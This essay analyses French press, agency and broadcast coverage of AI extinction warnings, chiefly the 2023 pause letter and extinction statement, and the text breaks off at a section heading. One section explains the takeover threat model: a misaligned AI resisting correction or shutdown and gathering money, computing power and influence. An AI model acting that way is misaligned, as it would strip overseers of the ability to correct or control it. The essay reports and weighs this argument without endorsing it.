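# How the French press has covered warnings of human extinction from AI since 2023

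## Which warnings and which French media are in question?

Since March 2023, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned repeatedly that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Specialists call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. French newspapers, broadcasters and the national news agency have covered the warnings from the first open letter of 2023 to the resignations and calls for a slowdown of September 2026.

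The warnings began in the spring of 2023 with two texts, a letter asking for a pause in AI development and a one-sentence statement about extinction. They are easy to confuse because they came out about nine weeks apart and some people signed both, but the signatories were asking for quite different things in each.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. The Institute is a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts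 would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories' requests to lawmakers included new regulators, tracking of very large computing resources, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The drafters put their reasons mostly as questions. They ask whether people should let machines flood the public sphere with propaganda, automate away every job, even the fulfilling ones, build minds that might one day replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter never uses the word "extinction", so a journalist who presented it as a forecast of extinction went further than the signatories had. The first footnote is similarly mixed, citing both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. An editor could accurately have presented the letter as a story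 about disinformation, jobs or machines taking over.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter themselves after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. The Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but Akhil (2023) had already put the number at over 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March. Pranksters had added false names in the first days, which may explain part of the gap.

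The letter became famous because Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Some specialists from France also signed, including Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Vincent Corruble, all of Sorbonne University. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected the call for a voluntary pause, as Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that May. Bengio, who also signed, told reporters that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

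### The extinction statement

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May 2023. After a short preamble about how hard people find it to voice concern about the most severe risks, its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told O'Brien that he had deliberately kept it to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the likeliest dangers and the best remedies could all sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who signed, is a researcher known for predicting that AI will kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it. He called the sentence "a tent large enough to include me" in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*.

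In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list. This time the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too. The organisers also took more care than in March. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they verified each name by email or personal contact, and they noted that no leader from Meta had signed. The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who then led AI research at Meta. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) remarked on his absence because he had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and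 Bengio. Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who won the same prize in 2007, did sign, so French editors could choose either laureate as a prominent voice from home.

The March signatories asked for a specific policy with a deadline and listed several dangers. The May signatories named one danger and asked the world to treat it as a priority, but proposed no remedy. The suspicion that such warnings are a form of advertising has stronger grounds in the second case. The leaders of the leading companies had refused the pause, which would have stopped them from training their next models, but two months later they signed a sentence that committed them to nothing. However, more than a hundred professors of AI also signed the May text, and some of the March signatories had commercial interests too, including Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI.

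### Why anyone expects extinction

Several companies openly aim to build systems that match or beat people at almost any task, and a system that surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work would be a superintelligence. Engineers do not write the aims of such a system line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and it may end up with aims they did not intend. People who warn of extinction argue, roughly, that a system with the wrong aim would have a reason to resist correction, because it would achieve less of that aim if people retrained it or switched it off. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose. If it outperformed the people trying to correct it, they might fail, and it could then push humanity aside without any hatred, much as people have done to animals whose land they wanted.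 David Krueger, the Cambridge computer scientist who helped to push for the May statement, told O'Brien that a system need not be self-aware to threaten humanity. Hendrycks added that nobody was attributing such a danger to the chatbots of 2023. Some opponents doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all. Others doubt that its aims would go so badly wrong, or that engineers would notice too late. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he was setting out the arguments partly because he would like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

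### The French media

Le Monde is regarded as France's newspaper of record. The Local's *Explained* (2021), a guide to the French press for English speakers, describes it as centre-left, although the paper calls itself non-partisan. Le Figaro is the main conservative daily. Libération is left-wing, and Deminier (2025) describes its main concerns as social struggles, civil rights and civil liberties. Les Echos is a pro-market financial daily. According to the Reuters Institute's *France* (2026), Le Monde has over 600,000 digital subscriptions and Le Figaro 315,000.

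These labels are approximate. The BBC's *France media guide* describes Libération as only "centre-left leaning", and the Pew Research Center found that French news users on both the left and the right tend to place Le Monde, the public channel France 2 and the news channel BFM close to their own opinions. There is also some reason for caution in predicting a paper's treatment of AI from its politics, for example by expecting Libération to be suspicious of the companies and Les Echos to be attentive to the market. *Media Polarization*, by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, concluded that the established titles, from Libération to Le Figaro, form a single core to which all other media refer, and that the main divide is between that core and the partisan sites outside it. Newspapers that follow one another this closely may well cover an American open letter in much the same way, even if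 their politics differ.

They also share a supplier, Agence France-Presse (AFP). It is one of the three large world news agencies, with 2,400 employees and offices in 151 countries, and the only one of the three with a complete service in French, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Presentation of Agence France Presse*. Subscribing newspapers, broadcasters and websites may publish its journalists' dispatches. According to Éduscol, the education ministry's service for teachers, the most urgent dispatch is a "flash", for exceptional world news, followed by an "alert", a single line that brings an important event to the attention of every client. Some of those clients help to run the agency. The Ministry of Culture's *Présentation de l'Agence France Presse* lists five representatives of the daily newspapers and two of the public broadcasters among the board members.

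Public broadcasting is split among several companies. Radio France runs the speech station France Inter and the news station franceinfo. France Télévisions runs France 2, France 3 and France 5. France 24 and Radio France Internationale (RFI) serve audiences abroad, and Arte is a Franco-German cultural channel. The companies work largely separately, except on franceinfo, which the Reuters Institute described in an earlier country profile as a joint radio, television and online outlet.

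Among private broadcasters, TF1 is the main general-interest channel and RTL is one of the biggest commercial radio stations. BFMTV and CNews broadcast news and debate around the clock. Deminier describes BFMTV as favouring live coverage and spectacle, and CNews, which belongs to the Bolloré group, as having a conservative editorial line centred on national identity.

Newspapers are the easiest of these media to search, but they reach the fewest people. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 12 percent of French respondents said they got news from print in a given week, less than half the level of ten years earlier, and 12 percent paid for news online. Many people will have come across the extinction warnings on television, on the radio or in a free article on a phone. Conclusions about "the French press" drawn from the archives of four dailies leave out most of that coverage.

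### Frames

A frame is the angle from which a journalist presents a matter. It guides readers on what the matter is about, who is responsible and how to judge it. Suppose that three hundred researchers and company heads sign a text warning that AI could end humanity. Three editors might write:

- "AI could wipe out humanity, its own creators warn"
- "AI bosses sell their products with talk of the apocalypse"
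- "Silicon Valley has watched *Terminator* once too often"

All three headlines report the same event. A reader of the first will worry about the machines and perhaps look to governments for help. A reader of the second, which illustrates the marketing frame, will worry about the companies instead. A reader of the third, which illustrates the science-fiction frame, will see no reason to worry but may doubt the signatories' judgement.

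Real headlines from 30 May 2023 divided in a similar way. Roose's article in the New York Times had a plainly alarming headline, and the German broadcaster DW used nearly the same words in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The Center for AI Safety had already provided the alarm by claiming, in the headline of its press release, that scientists put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Any editor who copied this would have exaggerated the statement, whose signatories had compared priorities, not the size or probability of the two risks.

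Whether the warnings are marketing is a separate question from how often journalists frame them that way, and a warning that company heads profit from may also be correct. Journalists can also report a frame without adopting it. O'Brien gave one sentence to critics who complained that the makers of AI were hyping their products and drawing attention away from harms that already needed regulation. The second half of that complaint is known as the distraction argument. O'Brien followed it with Hendrycks's reply that society can deal with both existing harms and the risk of extinction, and the article as a whole treats the warning as serious news. It would be a mistake to count the article as dismissive because it contains the word "hype".

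### Reports, dispatches and opinions

It also matters who wrote the text. In a news report, the newspaper's journalist chooses the angle and the people to quote. News agencies, in France mostly AFP, write wire copy, but the newspaper's editors decide whether to run it and may write a new headline. In an interview, the journalist picks the guest and the questions, but the opinions are the guest's. An editorial gives the newspaper's position. A *tribune* is an opinion article by an outside contributor, often an academic or a politician, and expresses only that person's views. Similarly, a guest who calls the danger absurd on a BFMTV panel does not speak for the channel.

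A hypothetical daily publishes ten items in the week after a warning. Five are AFP dispatches with alarming headlines, three are op-eds by researchers who call the fear a fantasy, one is an interview with a fourth sceptic, and one is a report by the paper's technology correspondent. Counting all ten would make half the paper's coverage look alarmed and 40% look dismissive, although its own staff wrote only the report and the interview questions. If four competitors run the same five dispatches, the count for the French press rises to twenty-five alarming articles, all from AFP.

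The borrowed and invited pieces still reveal something about the newspaper, because its editors chose them. A paper that published sceptical tribunes for three years and none from the other side would have shown a preference. To establish such a preference, a researcher would need a long run of tribunes and, ideally, the ones the editors rejected.

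## How did French media report the pause letter of March 2023?

French media began reporting the pause letter on Wednesday 29 March 2023, at first mainly as a story about Elon Musk. By the end of the week, they were covering it as one of several negative stories about ChatGPT. In April, philosophers and columnists discussed the letter, and some thought the signatories had confused science fiction with reality. Nobody appears to have counted the French articles about the letter, so it is unclear how common each interpretation was.

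### The first reports

Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023) was one of the earliest reports from Paris, published in English. The newspaper credits no agency, but the Paris dateline and subheading style match AFP's, so this is probably AFP's first English dispatch on the letter. It opens by reporting that "Billionaire mogul Elon Musk and a range of experts" want a pause to allow time to make sure powerful AI systems are safe.

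The reporter gives readers several reasons to wonder about the motives of the people asking for a pause. Musk was an early investor in OpenAI and sat on its board for years, Tesla develops its own AI, and his money funds the Future of Life Institute. Emad Mostaque, another signatory, runs a competitor of OpenAI. The reporter makes no accusation, but ends the article by citing the author Cory Doctorow, who had compared the AI industry to a "pump and dump" scheme, in which promoters talk up a share to sell it. Doctorow thought that both the potential and the threat of AI had been massively overhyped. He was describing the industry rather than the letter, but placing his remark at the end of the article makes it look like a response to the letter.

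The dispatch gives less space to the dangers. The reporter quotes the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", notes that the signatories did not detail the dangers revealed by GPT-4, and instead cites Gary Marcus, a New York University researcher and signatory who had long argued that chatbots could spread disinformation on a huge scale. The reporter leaves out the signatories' questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. Readers who relied on the dispatch learned more about Musk's business interests than about the outcome that most worried some of the other signatories.

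French-language reports described the risks in broader and vaguer terms than the letter had. Judging from a link in a later column by Koenig, Les Echos ran a headline that Musk and experts were calling for a pause and citing "major risks for humanity". The Belgian daily La Libre used the same phrase, also in quotation marks. The signatories had written of "profound risks to society and humanity", and two newspapers are unlikely to have made the same changes independently. The most likely common source is a French AFP dispatch. "Risks to society" easily includes propaganda and unemployment, while "major risks for humanity" on its own sounds more like a warning of extinction.

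Smaller outlets also led with Musk. PaperGeek, a French technology site, began with his worries and pointed out that he wanted to build his own model because he found ChatGPT "too woke". Journalists could have led with Yoshua Bengio instead. On the same day, Mila issued a press release in French that named him in its first sentence and invited the media to a question-and-answer session. If the stories had led with Bengio, readers would have found it harder to dismiss the letter as a rival's attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

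### A bad week for ChatGPT

*Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité* (Lovens, 2023), a round-up of the week for La Libre, mentions the pause letter only towards the end, where it reports that the letter had quickly caused controversy in the United States and Europe. It treats as the main event that Friday's decision by the Italian data protection authority to block ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and did not check users' ages. On the Tuesday, La Libre had revealed the suicide of a young Belgian man after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. About fifty Belgian academics had asked for a stronger version of the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI.

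Some of that controversy came from people whose work the signatories had relied on. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the paper on large language models cited in the letter's first footnote, was among those who called the letter sensationalist and accused it of promoting a dystopian science-fiction scenario at the expense of present problems. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Commentators in France could therefore draw on an existing science-fiction objection, and several contrasted a death and a ban with a danger that nobody could yet point to.

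Most French articles about ChatGPT probably discussed neither the pause letter nor human extinction. In *ChatGPT*, a report by engineering students at Mines Paris, Antsiforova, Azzam and colleagues (2024) mapped the vocabulary of 1,000 articles in French about the chatbot. Much of it concerned the benefits for different parts of the economy, and legal questions were central. They labelled two clusters of vocabulary "what it offers the lawyer" and "French strategy". Their sample covers ChatGPT rather than the letter and is not broken down by month, so it gives only a rough idea of the coverage surrounding the warnings.

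### Les Echos and the translated letter

Les Echos printed a French translation of the letter, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités* (its heading misdated 2022), so that readers could check what the signatories had asked for. The translation is close to the English, but the translator changed "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds" to "digital systems" and "non-human systems", and left out the word "general" in the reference to OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence. These changes made the letter sound more like a text about engineering.

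Other French writers used *esprits*, which means both "minds" and "spirits". *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), the English version of an article by the French bioethics campaign group Alliance VITA, has the signatories asking about "non-human spirits". The same question could strike a French reader as technical or almost supernatural, depending on the translation.

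The only signatories named in the editor's note at the end of the Les Echos version were Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, none of whom is an AI researcher.

According to Alliance VITA, Les Echos argued in an editorial that large economic transformations happen gradually. The association took this as an answer to the signatories' urgency about jobs. One of the paper's columnists also wrote a piece about the letter.

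### Gaspard Koenig's column

Koenig, a philosopher and essayist, wrote his column after the Italian decision. In 2019 he had already travelled from Cambridge to San Francisco, Shanghai and Tel Aviv, interviewing 125 researchers, investors, officials and artists about AI, as he recounted in ForkLog's *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*.

He begins by asking what people should be afraid of. He writes that the petitioners mostly fear a "general" or "hard" AI, one with a form of consciousness that would allow it to free itself from its creators and eventually destroy all life on earth. He calls this an old fantasy, long popular in science fiction.

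Koenig traces the fear to Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, whom he describes as astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios and accuses of reducing intelligence to computing power. He prefers the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argues that the body takes part in thinking through processes such as homeostasis, which keeps an organism's internal state stable. Koenig infers that people can make decisions and give things meaning because they have bodies. A superintelligence has no body, he argues, so it would have no purposes and could want neither good nor evil. He concludes that anyone who believes otherwise is a dualist like Descartes, convinced that the mind is all-powerful on its own.

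This argument is about whether machines can have aims, and a reader can assess it without the letter. But the column describes the letter inaccurately. The signatories never mention consciousness, either in English or in the translation that Koenig's own newspaper had printed. They also don't predict the destruction of all life, and they ask about propaganda and jobs before asking about minds that might replace people. Koenig says that Musk and the researchers drafted the petition, but the Institute's staff wrote it and the others signed it. He is right that Tegmark is a cosmologist, but Bostrom is a philosopher.

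Koenig had some grounds for his reading. The letter's first footnote cites Bostrom, Tegmark is a founder of the Institute, and some signatories do fear extinction. He could fairly have written that this fear lay behind the letter, but he presented it as the petitioners' main fear. He also brought in consciousness, which makes the idea much easier to associate with films and novels. People who warn of extinction generally do not think the danger depends on AI being conscious.

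In the second half of the column, Koenig worries instead about the effect of chatbots on truth. He writes that ChatGPT gives probable sources rather than exact ones and that nobody can retrace how it arrived at an answer, so its statements can be neither proved nor refuted. When he asked it who Gaspard Koenig was, everything in the reply was slightly wrong, though nothing was entirely false. Given how conspiracy theories spread online, he thinks society faces "a cognitive nuclear bomb". He wants governments to intervene quickly but doubts they can coordinate.

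Koenig ends up much nearer to the signatories than he starts. He presents the collapse of truth as the real danger, one he says they overlooked, but they had asked about propaganda and untruth first. His point about unverifiable answers differs from theirs about propaganda and is arguably deeper, though it still falls within the worries the letter lists. In a survey of French coverage, the column would count as both dismissive of extinction and alarmed about AI.

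### The reviews, Le Monde and the broadcasters

The monthly review Esprit published a longer and more careful criticism, *Moratoire artificiel*, by the philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023). He grants that discrimination, loss of control, insecure jobs and disinformation are reasons to go slowly, but he objects mostly to the remedy. He argues that laboratories could carry on training in secret, which would make a fairly open field opaque, that dominant companies would have no reason to accept limits, and that rival states could not agree on binding ones. He also asks how a threat can be so serious if a six-month break is enough to neutralise it. Bengio, who had signed the letter, agreed that six months would not be enough, so this objection counts against the length of the pause more than against the seriousness of the danger.

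Innerarity suspects that the pause might be an alliance of companies that were losing the race or, conversely, that it might protect the companies that already had large models. He finds it striking that Musk, who had dismantled ethics committees in his own businesses, was among the first to sign. He says that the letter describes "a fictional world" in which AI could defeat human intelligence, exaggerates what the systems can do, and so diverts attention from existing problems. The marketing frame, the science-fiction frame and the distraction argument all appear within six pages. Yet Innerarity sees some value in the letter, because it made more people aware that something important was at stake. He agrees with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who had said it was good that the letter existed.

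Like several other critics, Innerarity overstates the scope of the proposed pause. He warns that halting AI research in medicine would be a grave mistake, but the signatories had explicitly said they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general.

Alliance VITA, an association rather than a news outlet, was much harsher in its article of 14 April, which shows how far suspicion of the letter had spread beyond the press within about two weeks. It described the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control as "pure science-fiction" and the letter as part of a communication plan to promote recent products and attract money. As evidence, it pointed out that the Musk Foundation had provided about €3.5 million of the Institute's €4 million in funding for 2021, and that Musk was investing heavily in AI at Twitter while calling for a pause. The association also wrongly counted Microsoft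 among the first signatories. The error matters because its theory of a sales campaign rests partly on Microsoft's interest in promoting OpenAI.

On 28 April, Le Monde published an interview by Claire Legros with Yann LeCun, which Antsiforova and colleagues cite as an example of opposition to a slowdown. The headline gives LeCun's opinion that the very idea of slowing AI research resembles "a new obscurantism". It attributes the opinion to him and identifies him as a director at Meta, so readers could see his interest in the matter. The editors still chose to put a strong attack on a pause in the headline.

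France Inter radio interviewed Laurence Devillers, who explained that ChatGPT's sources are neither referenced nor authenticated. Alliance VITA used her remarks against the letter, and Koenig cited her on the same problem. Neither mentions that Devillers had signed the letter. At France Télévisions, Bremme (2023) gave a whole section of the media-trends review *MédIAs Nouvelle génération* to "post-truth". One headline there is a warning that the real danger is trusting too much in an AI that is far less intelligent than people think. The review was aimed at people interested in the media business, and it is little evidence of what viewers saw on the evening news.

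### Support for the pause

Some French publications also printed arguments for a pause, though often from foreign writers. On 6 April the weekly Courrier international, which translates articles from foreign newspapers, ran *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !*, in which the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan (2023) doubted that six months would be enough. In May, Grallet and Pons (2023) published a debate between a signatory and an opponent, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*. Their introduction mentioned Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, and framed the debate as a question of which country would dominate the world.

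European Scientist's editorial *ChatGPT un nouvel outil au service de l'algorithmocratie* compared the appeal with Asilomar, the 1975 meeting in California where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Koenig, by contrast, had offered readers a precedent from fiction.

Jean-Philippe Ardouin, a deputy from President Macron's party, was also sympathetic to the letter. He quoted its line about systems that nobody, "not even their creators", can understand, predict or reliably control. His French wording is identical to the translation in Les Echos, so he or his staff had probably read it there or in a shared source. Ardouin urged prudence and asked the government to protect internet users, especially the young, from ChatGPT, but he did not mention extinction in his request.

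Raja Chatila, Vincent Corruble and Devillers had all signed the letter and could have argued in French for the pause. Searching for their names in the opinion pages from April 2023 would be a good test of how willing editors were to print the case for it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) published the best-known English version of the science-fiction objection, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, within days of the letter. They accepted in the subtitle that misinformation, the impact on labour and safety are all risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

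Koenig and Innerarity make a similar contrast between an imaginary danger and a real one, but neither mentions the two Americans. Koenig cites Damasio, Spinoza, Devillers and an article co-written by Henry Kissinger. Innerarity cites the philosopher Otto Neurath and a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every car. Columnists do not always name what they have read, so some influence is possible. But both men reason from philosophy, and Koenig does not discuss labour, which makes it more likely that they reached the same conclusion independently.

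### How later writers described the letter

Some later accounts described the letter's request as broader than it was. In July 2023, Cédric O (2023), France's former secretary of state for digital affairs and by then an adviser to the French AI company Mistral, opened an article by recalling a call for a six-month moratorium on "the development of generative artificial intelligence systems". The letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left most generative AI unaffected. Antsiforova and colleagues described the request even more broadly, as a pause in all research that involved training models.

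Nearly two years after the letter, an essay in the online review La Vie des idées (2025) described it as an example of a "mythology" in which a machine cleverer than people is always about to arrive. To counter this mythology, the essayist cited the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who had criticised such ideas since the 1960s. Like Koenig, the essayist credited the letter to "Elon Musk and other experts" instead of the Institute.

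## How did French media report the extinction statement of May 2023?

Agence France-Presse reported the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, the day it appeared. Its English dispatch gave critics several paragraphs. What seems to be its French dispatch quoted no critics and moved quickly from extinction to jobs and elections. At the end of June, the agency published an explainer on how AI might destroy humanity, and the French version began with science-fiction films. In the United States, some journalists were already asking whether the statement was a marketing exercise.

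These texts show what AFP was offering to Le Monde, Libération, Le Figaro and the French broadcasters, but not which headlines the newspapers wrote or whom France Inter, franceinfo, BFMTV, France 24 and RFI invited to answer the signatories. Conclusions about any one outlet would require checking its archives for those weeks.

### AFP's two dispatches

Boyle's English dispatch from Paris, *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023), describes the feared scenario in two of its twenty short paragraphs. In the first, Boyle introduces artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined idea of machines that can perform a wide range of functions and develop their own programming. In the second, he writes that people might lose control of superintelligent machines, with disastrous consequences for the species and the planet. He does not explain why people would lose control or what would happen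 next.

Boyle points out that the signatories gave no details either. But *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety divided the risks into eight categories, including chemical weapons designed by AI, people becoming completely dependent on machines, and synthetic minds that evolve beyond human control.

Boyle's dispatch gives critics more space than it gives the scenario. He reports complaints that the March pause letter had exaggerated the danger and repeated the talking points of people who promote AI, and he quotes the American academic Emily Bender, who had called the letter "dripping with AI hype". A hurried reader could easily take her remark as a response to the new statement. The March dispatch from Paris had ended similarly, with Cory Doctorow's comment on the whole industry.

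The dispatch opens with the risk of human extinction, but much of the rest concerns bias, and it ends with the results of a racial bias test. Bender and others objected that AI companies would not publish the sources of their data, so outsiders could not check whether the material was racist, sexist or politically slanted. Sam Altman had answered this the previous Friday, at a meeting with a small group of journalists in Paris. He told them that no gas mask would help if something went wrong with AI, but he also defended keeping the data secret and called his latest model "surprisingly non-biased".

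The French text survives in Le Progrès Égyptien, a French-language newspaper in Cairo, which credits no agency. It reads like AFP copy. Its phrase for what Elon Musk and the other March signatories had warned of, *des risques majeurs pour l'humanité*, supports this, because Les Echos and La Libre had used the same loose translation two months before.

The article does not mention machines escaping control or otherwise explain why the signatories feared extinction, and it quotes nobody in reply to them. The writer describes "general" AI as a technology with human cognitive abilities that is therefore likely to disrupt many occupations, and says Altman fears manipulated elections and upheaval in the labour market. The article ends with Altman's visit to Emmanuel Macron the week before, when they discussed how to balance protection with the benefits of AI.

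Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had chosen the word "extinction" to prevent this kind of drift. According to News 24's *Comment le risque existentiel est devenu le plus grand mème de l'IA*, he said that "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach inkblot test, in which everyone sees something different. His organisation used "extinction" to make clear that it did not mean economic damage, although many signatories also worried about other risks.

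The French text also seems to misattribute a quotation. It says Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that advances in AI brought "profound risks for society and humanity", but those words come from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. The newspaper had quoted the letter in its article about his departure from Google, and someone probably mistook the phrase for Hinton's. The same warning therefore appears twice in a short text, in an accurate translation credited to Hinton and a loose one credited to Musk.

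The French text also orders the names differently from the Center for AI Safety's press release, which put Hinton and Yoshua Bengio ahead of the company heads. It opens with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and mentions Hinton in the fourth sentence. It leaves out Bengio, although he was born in Paris and gives interviews in French, and Joseph Sifakis, the Turing laureate from Grenoble. Starting with the executives makes the statement look like an industry announcement, although, as Roose reported in The New York Times, the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it reached the big laboratories from there.

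The two dispatches may have differed less than these copies suggest, because agencies update their stories during the day and an editor in Cairo could have cut a critic's comments to save space. But if other clients received the same French text, the most widely available French account of the statement had an alarmed first line, was vague after that, and left out the marketing frame.

### Quotation marks around "extinction"

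Both dispatches put "extinction" in quotation marks, probably to quote the statement rather than to signal disbelief. Headlines in the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and DW quoted "risk of extinction" from the statement in the same way. Without quotation marks, the Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) is more alarming than any of the other headlines, and it turns a sentence about priorities into a prediction.

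Words in quotation marks aren't always a quotation. An editor wrote beneath the headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that leading minds had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", a phrase the signatories never used. Counting quotation marks is therefore a poor way to measure scepticism in French or in English.

### From Musk's motives to Altman's

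In March, the reporter in Paris had given readers several reasons to question Musk's motives. By the end of May, coverage mentioned Musk only as background. This time the heads of the leading companies had signed, and Popular Science also named Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), emphasized this change.

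Journalists now had more reason to be suspicious, since these people were selling the technology they warned about, but AFP did not pursue this very far. Boyle mentions the billions of dollars flowing into AI and says that Altman was touring the world to influence the debate. He doesn't say that the leaders of OpenAI and Google had rejected a pause two months earlier, or ask what they might gain from new rules. The French text presents Altman only as someone who often gives warnings. Neither text covers his interests as closely as the March dispatch covered Musk's.

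American journalists were blunter. The Los Angeles Times article now has a neutral headline, and the question of whether the warning is a marketing ploy appears only in the web address. Publishing software usually creates the address from the first headline, so an editor probably toned the headline down later. In the article, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with the executives' calls for regulation. The reporter compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules lawmakers wrote. The Center did not immediately answer questions about its funding.

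The other accusation came from Brian Merchant, a columnist at the same newspaper. He had argued in March, before Altman signed the statement, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Altman's signature made this existing suspicion of OpenAI easier to believe.

Futurism, an American technology site, came closer to accusing Altman of hypocrisy, mocking him for warning of extinction while doing more than perhaps anyone else alive to bring about advanced AI. Fast Company questioned the point of such letters in its headline, and Popular Science suggested in its own that this one might be hype. A photo caption in Popular Science listed harms that critics thought more pressing, including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. This distraction argument was circulating in the United States within days of the statement.

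So the suspicion was not distinctively French. Gaspard Koenig, Daniel Innerarity and others had voiced versions of it in French publications in April, but in late May several American magazines went further than AFP did in either language. The Associated Press, an American news agency, is a fairer comparison. O'Brien's article for the AP gave one sentence to the charge of hype. Boyle's English dispatch for AFP gave critics of the industry about four paragraphs, while AFP's French dispatch gave them none. In this small sample, the language of the dispatch made as much difference as the agency's nationality.

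### AFP's explainer

AFP returned to the subject four weeks later. Inquirer Technology, in the Philippines, published a full English version on 27 June as *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023). This time, four scenarios take up most of the article.

It begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent AI at a paperclip factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and pursues it so thoroughly that it turns the earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom was illustrating that a machine with the wrong goal can be dangerous without hating anyone.

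The journalist does not answer this argument and instead writes that many people dismiss Bostrom's ideas as science fiction, partly because he has argued that humanity is a computer simulation and supported theories close to eugenics. The journalist adds that Bostrom recently apologised for a racist message from the 1990s. None of this affects whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, though it may be good reason to dislike Bostrom. The description of his simulation argument is also inexact, because he presented a simulation as one of three possibilities.

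The second scenario is *The Terminator*. The journalist says that machines "surely need a physical form" to destroy humanity. This is far from obvious, because a program might pay or deceive people into acting for it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had written in 2021 that the film's scenario was unlikely in the coming decades, if ever, though it considered giving machines power over life and death an existential risk. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, doubted that AI would give machines higher reasoning or a desire to kill all humans. "Robots are not evil," she said. Bostrom's paperclip machine has no ill will, so only her doubt about reasoning is relevant to his scenario.

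The journalist then discusses chemical and biological weapons. Scientists who were using AI to discover drugs altered their program to look for harmful molecules, and in less than six hours it produced 40,000 that might be poisonous. The journalist presents this as evidence about language models like GPT-3, but the researchers had used a specialised program for drug discovery. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin made the article's best objection. She could imagine someone using AI to spread a poison such as anthrax more quickly, but thought this would be "a horrible, awful weapon" and not a threat to humanity's existence.

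In the last scenario, humanity slowly disappears. The philosopher Huw Price describes a future in which everyone left is technologically enhanced, and a bleaker one in which the species dies out with no successor. Stephen Hawking had said in 2014 that people would be unable to compete with machines. Hinton told the American broadcaster PBS that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". No sceptic responds to Price, Hawking or Hinton.

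Of the people quoted in the article, only Dautenhahn and Bryson spoke to AFP. The journalist took Bengio's words from an event, Price's from a promotional video, and Hawking's and Hinton's from other broadcasters. The two sceptics could therefore comment on the scenarios, but nobody who took extinction seriously could reply.

### The French version and its copies

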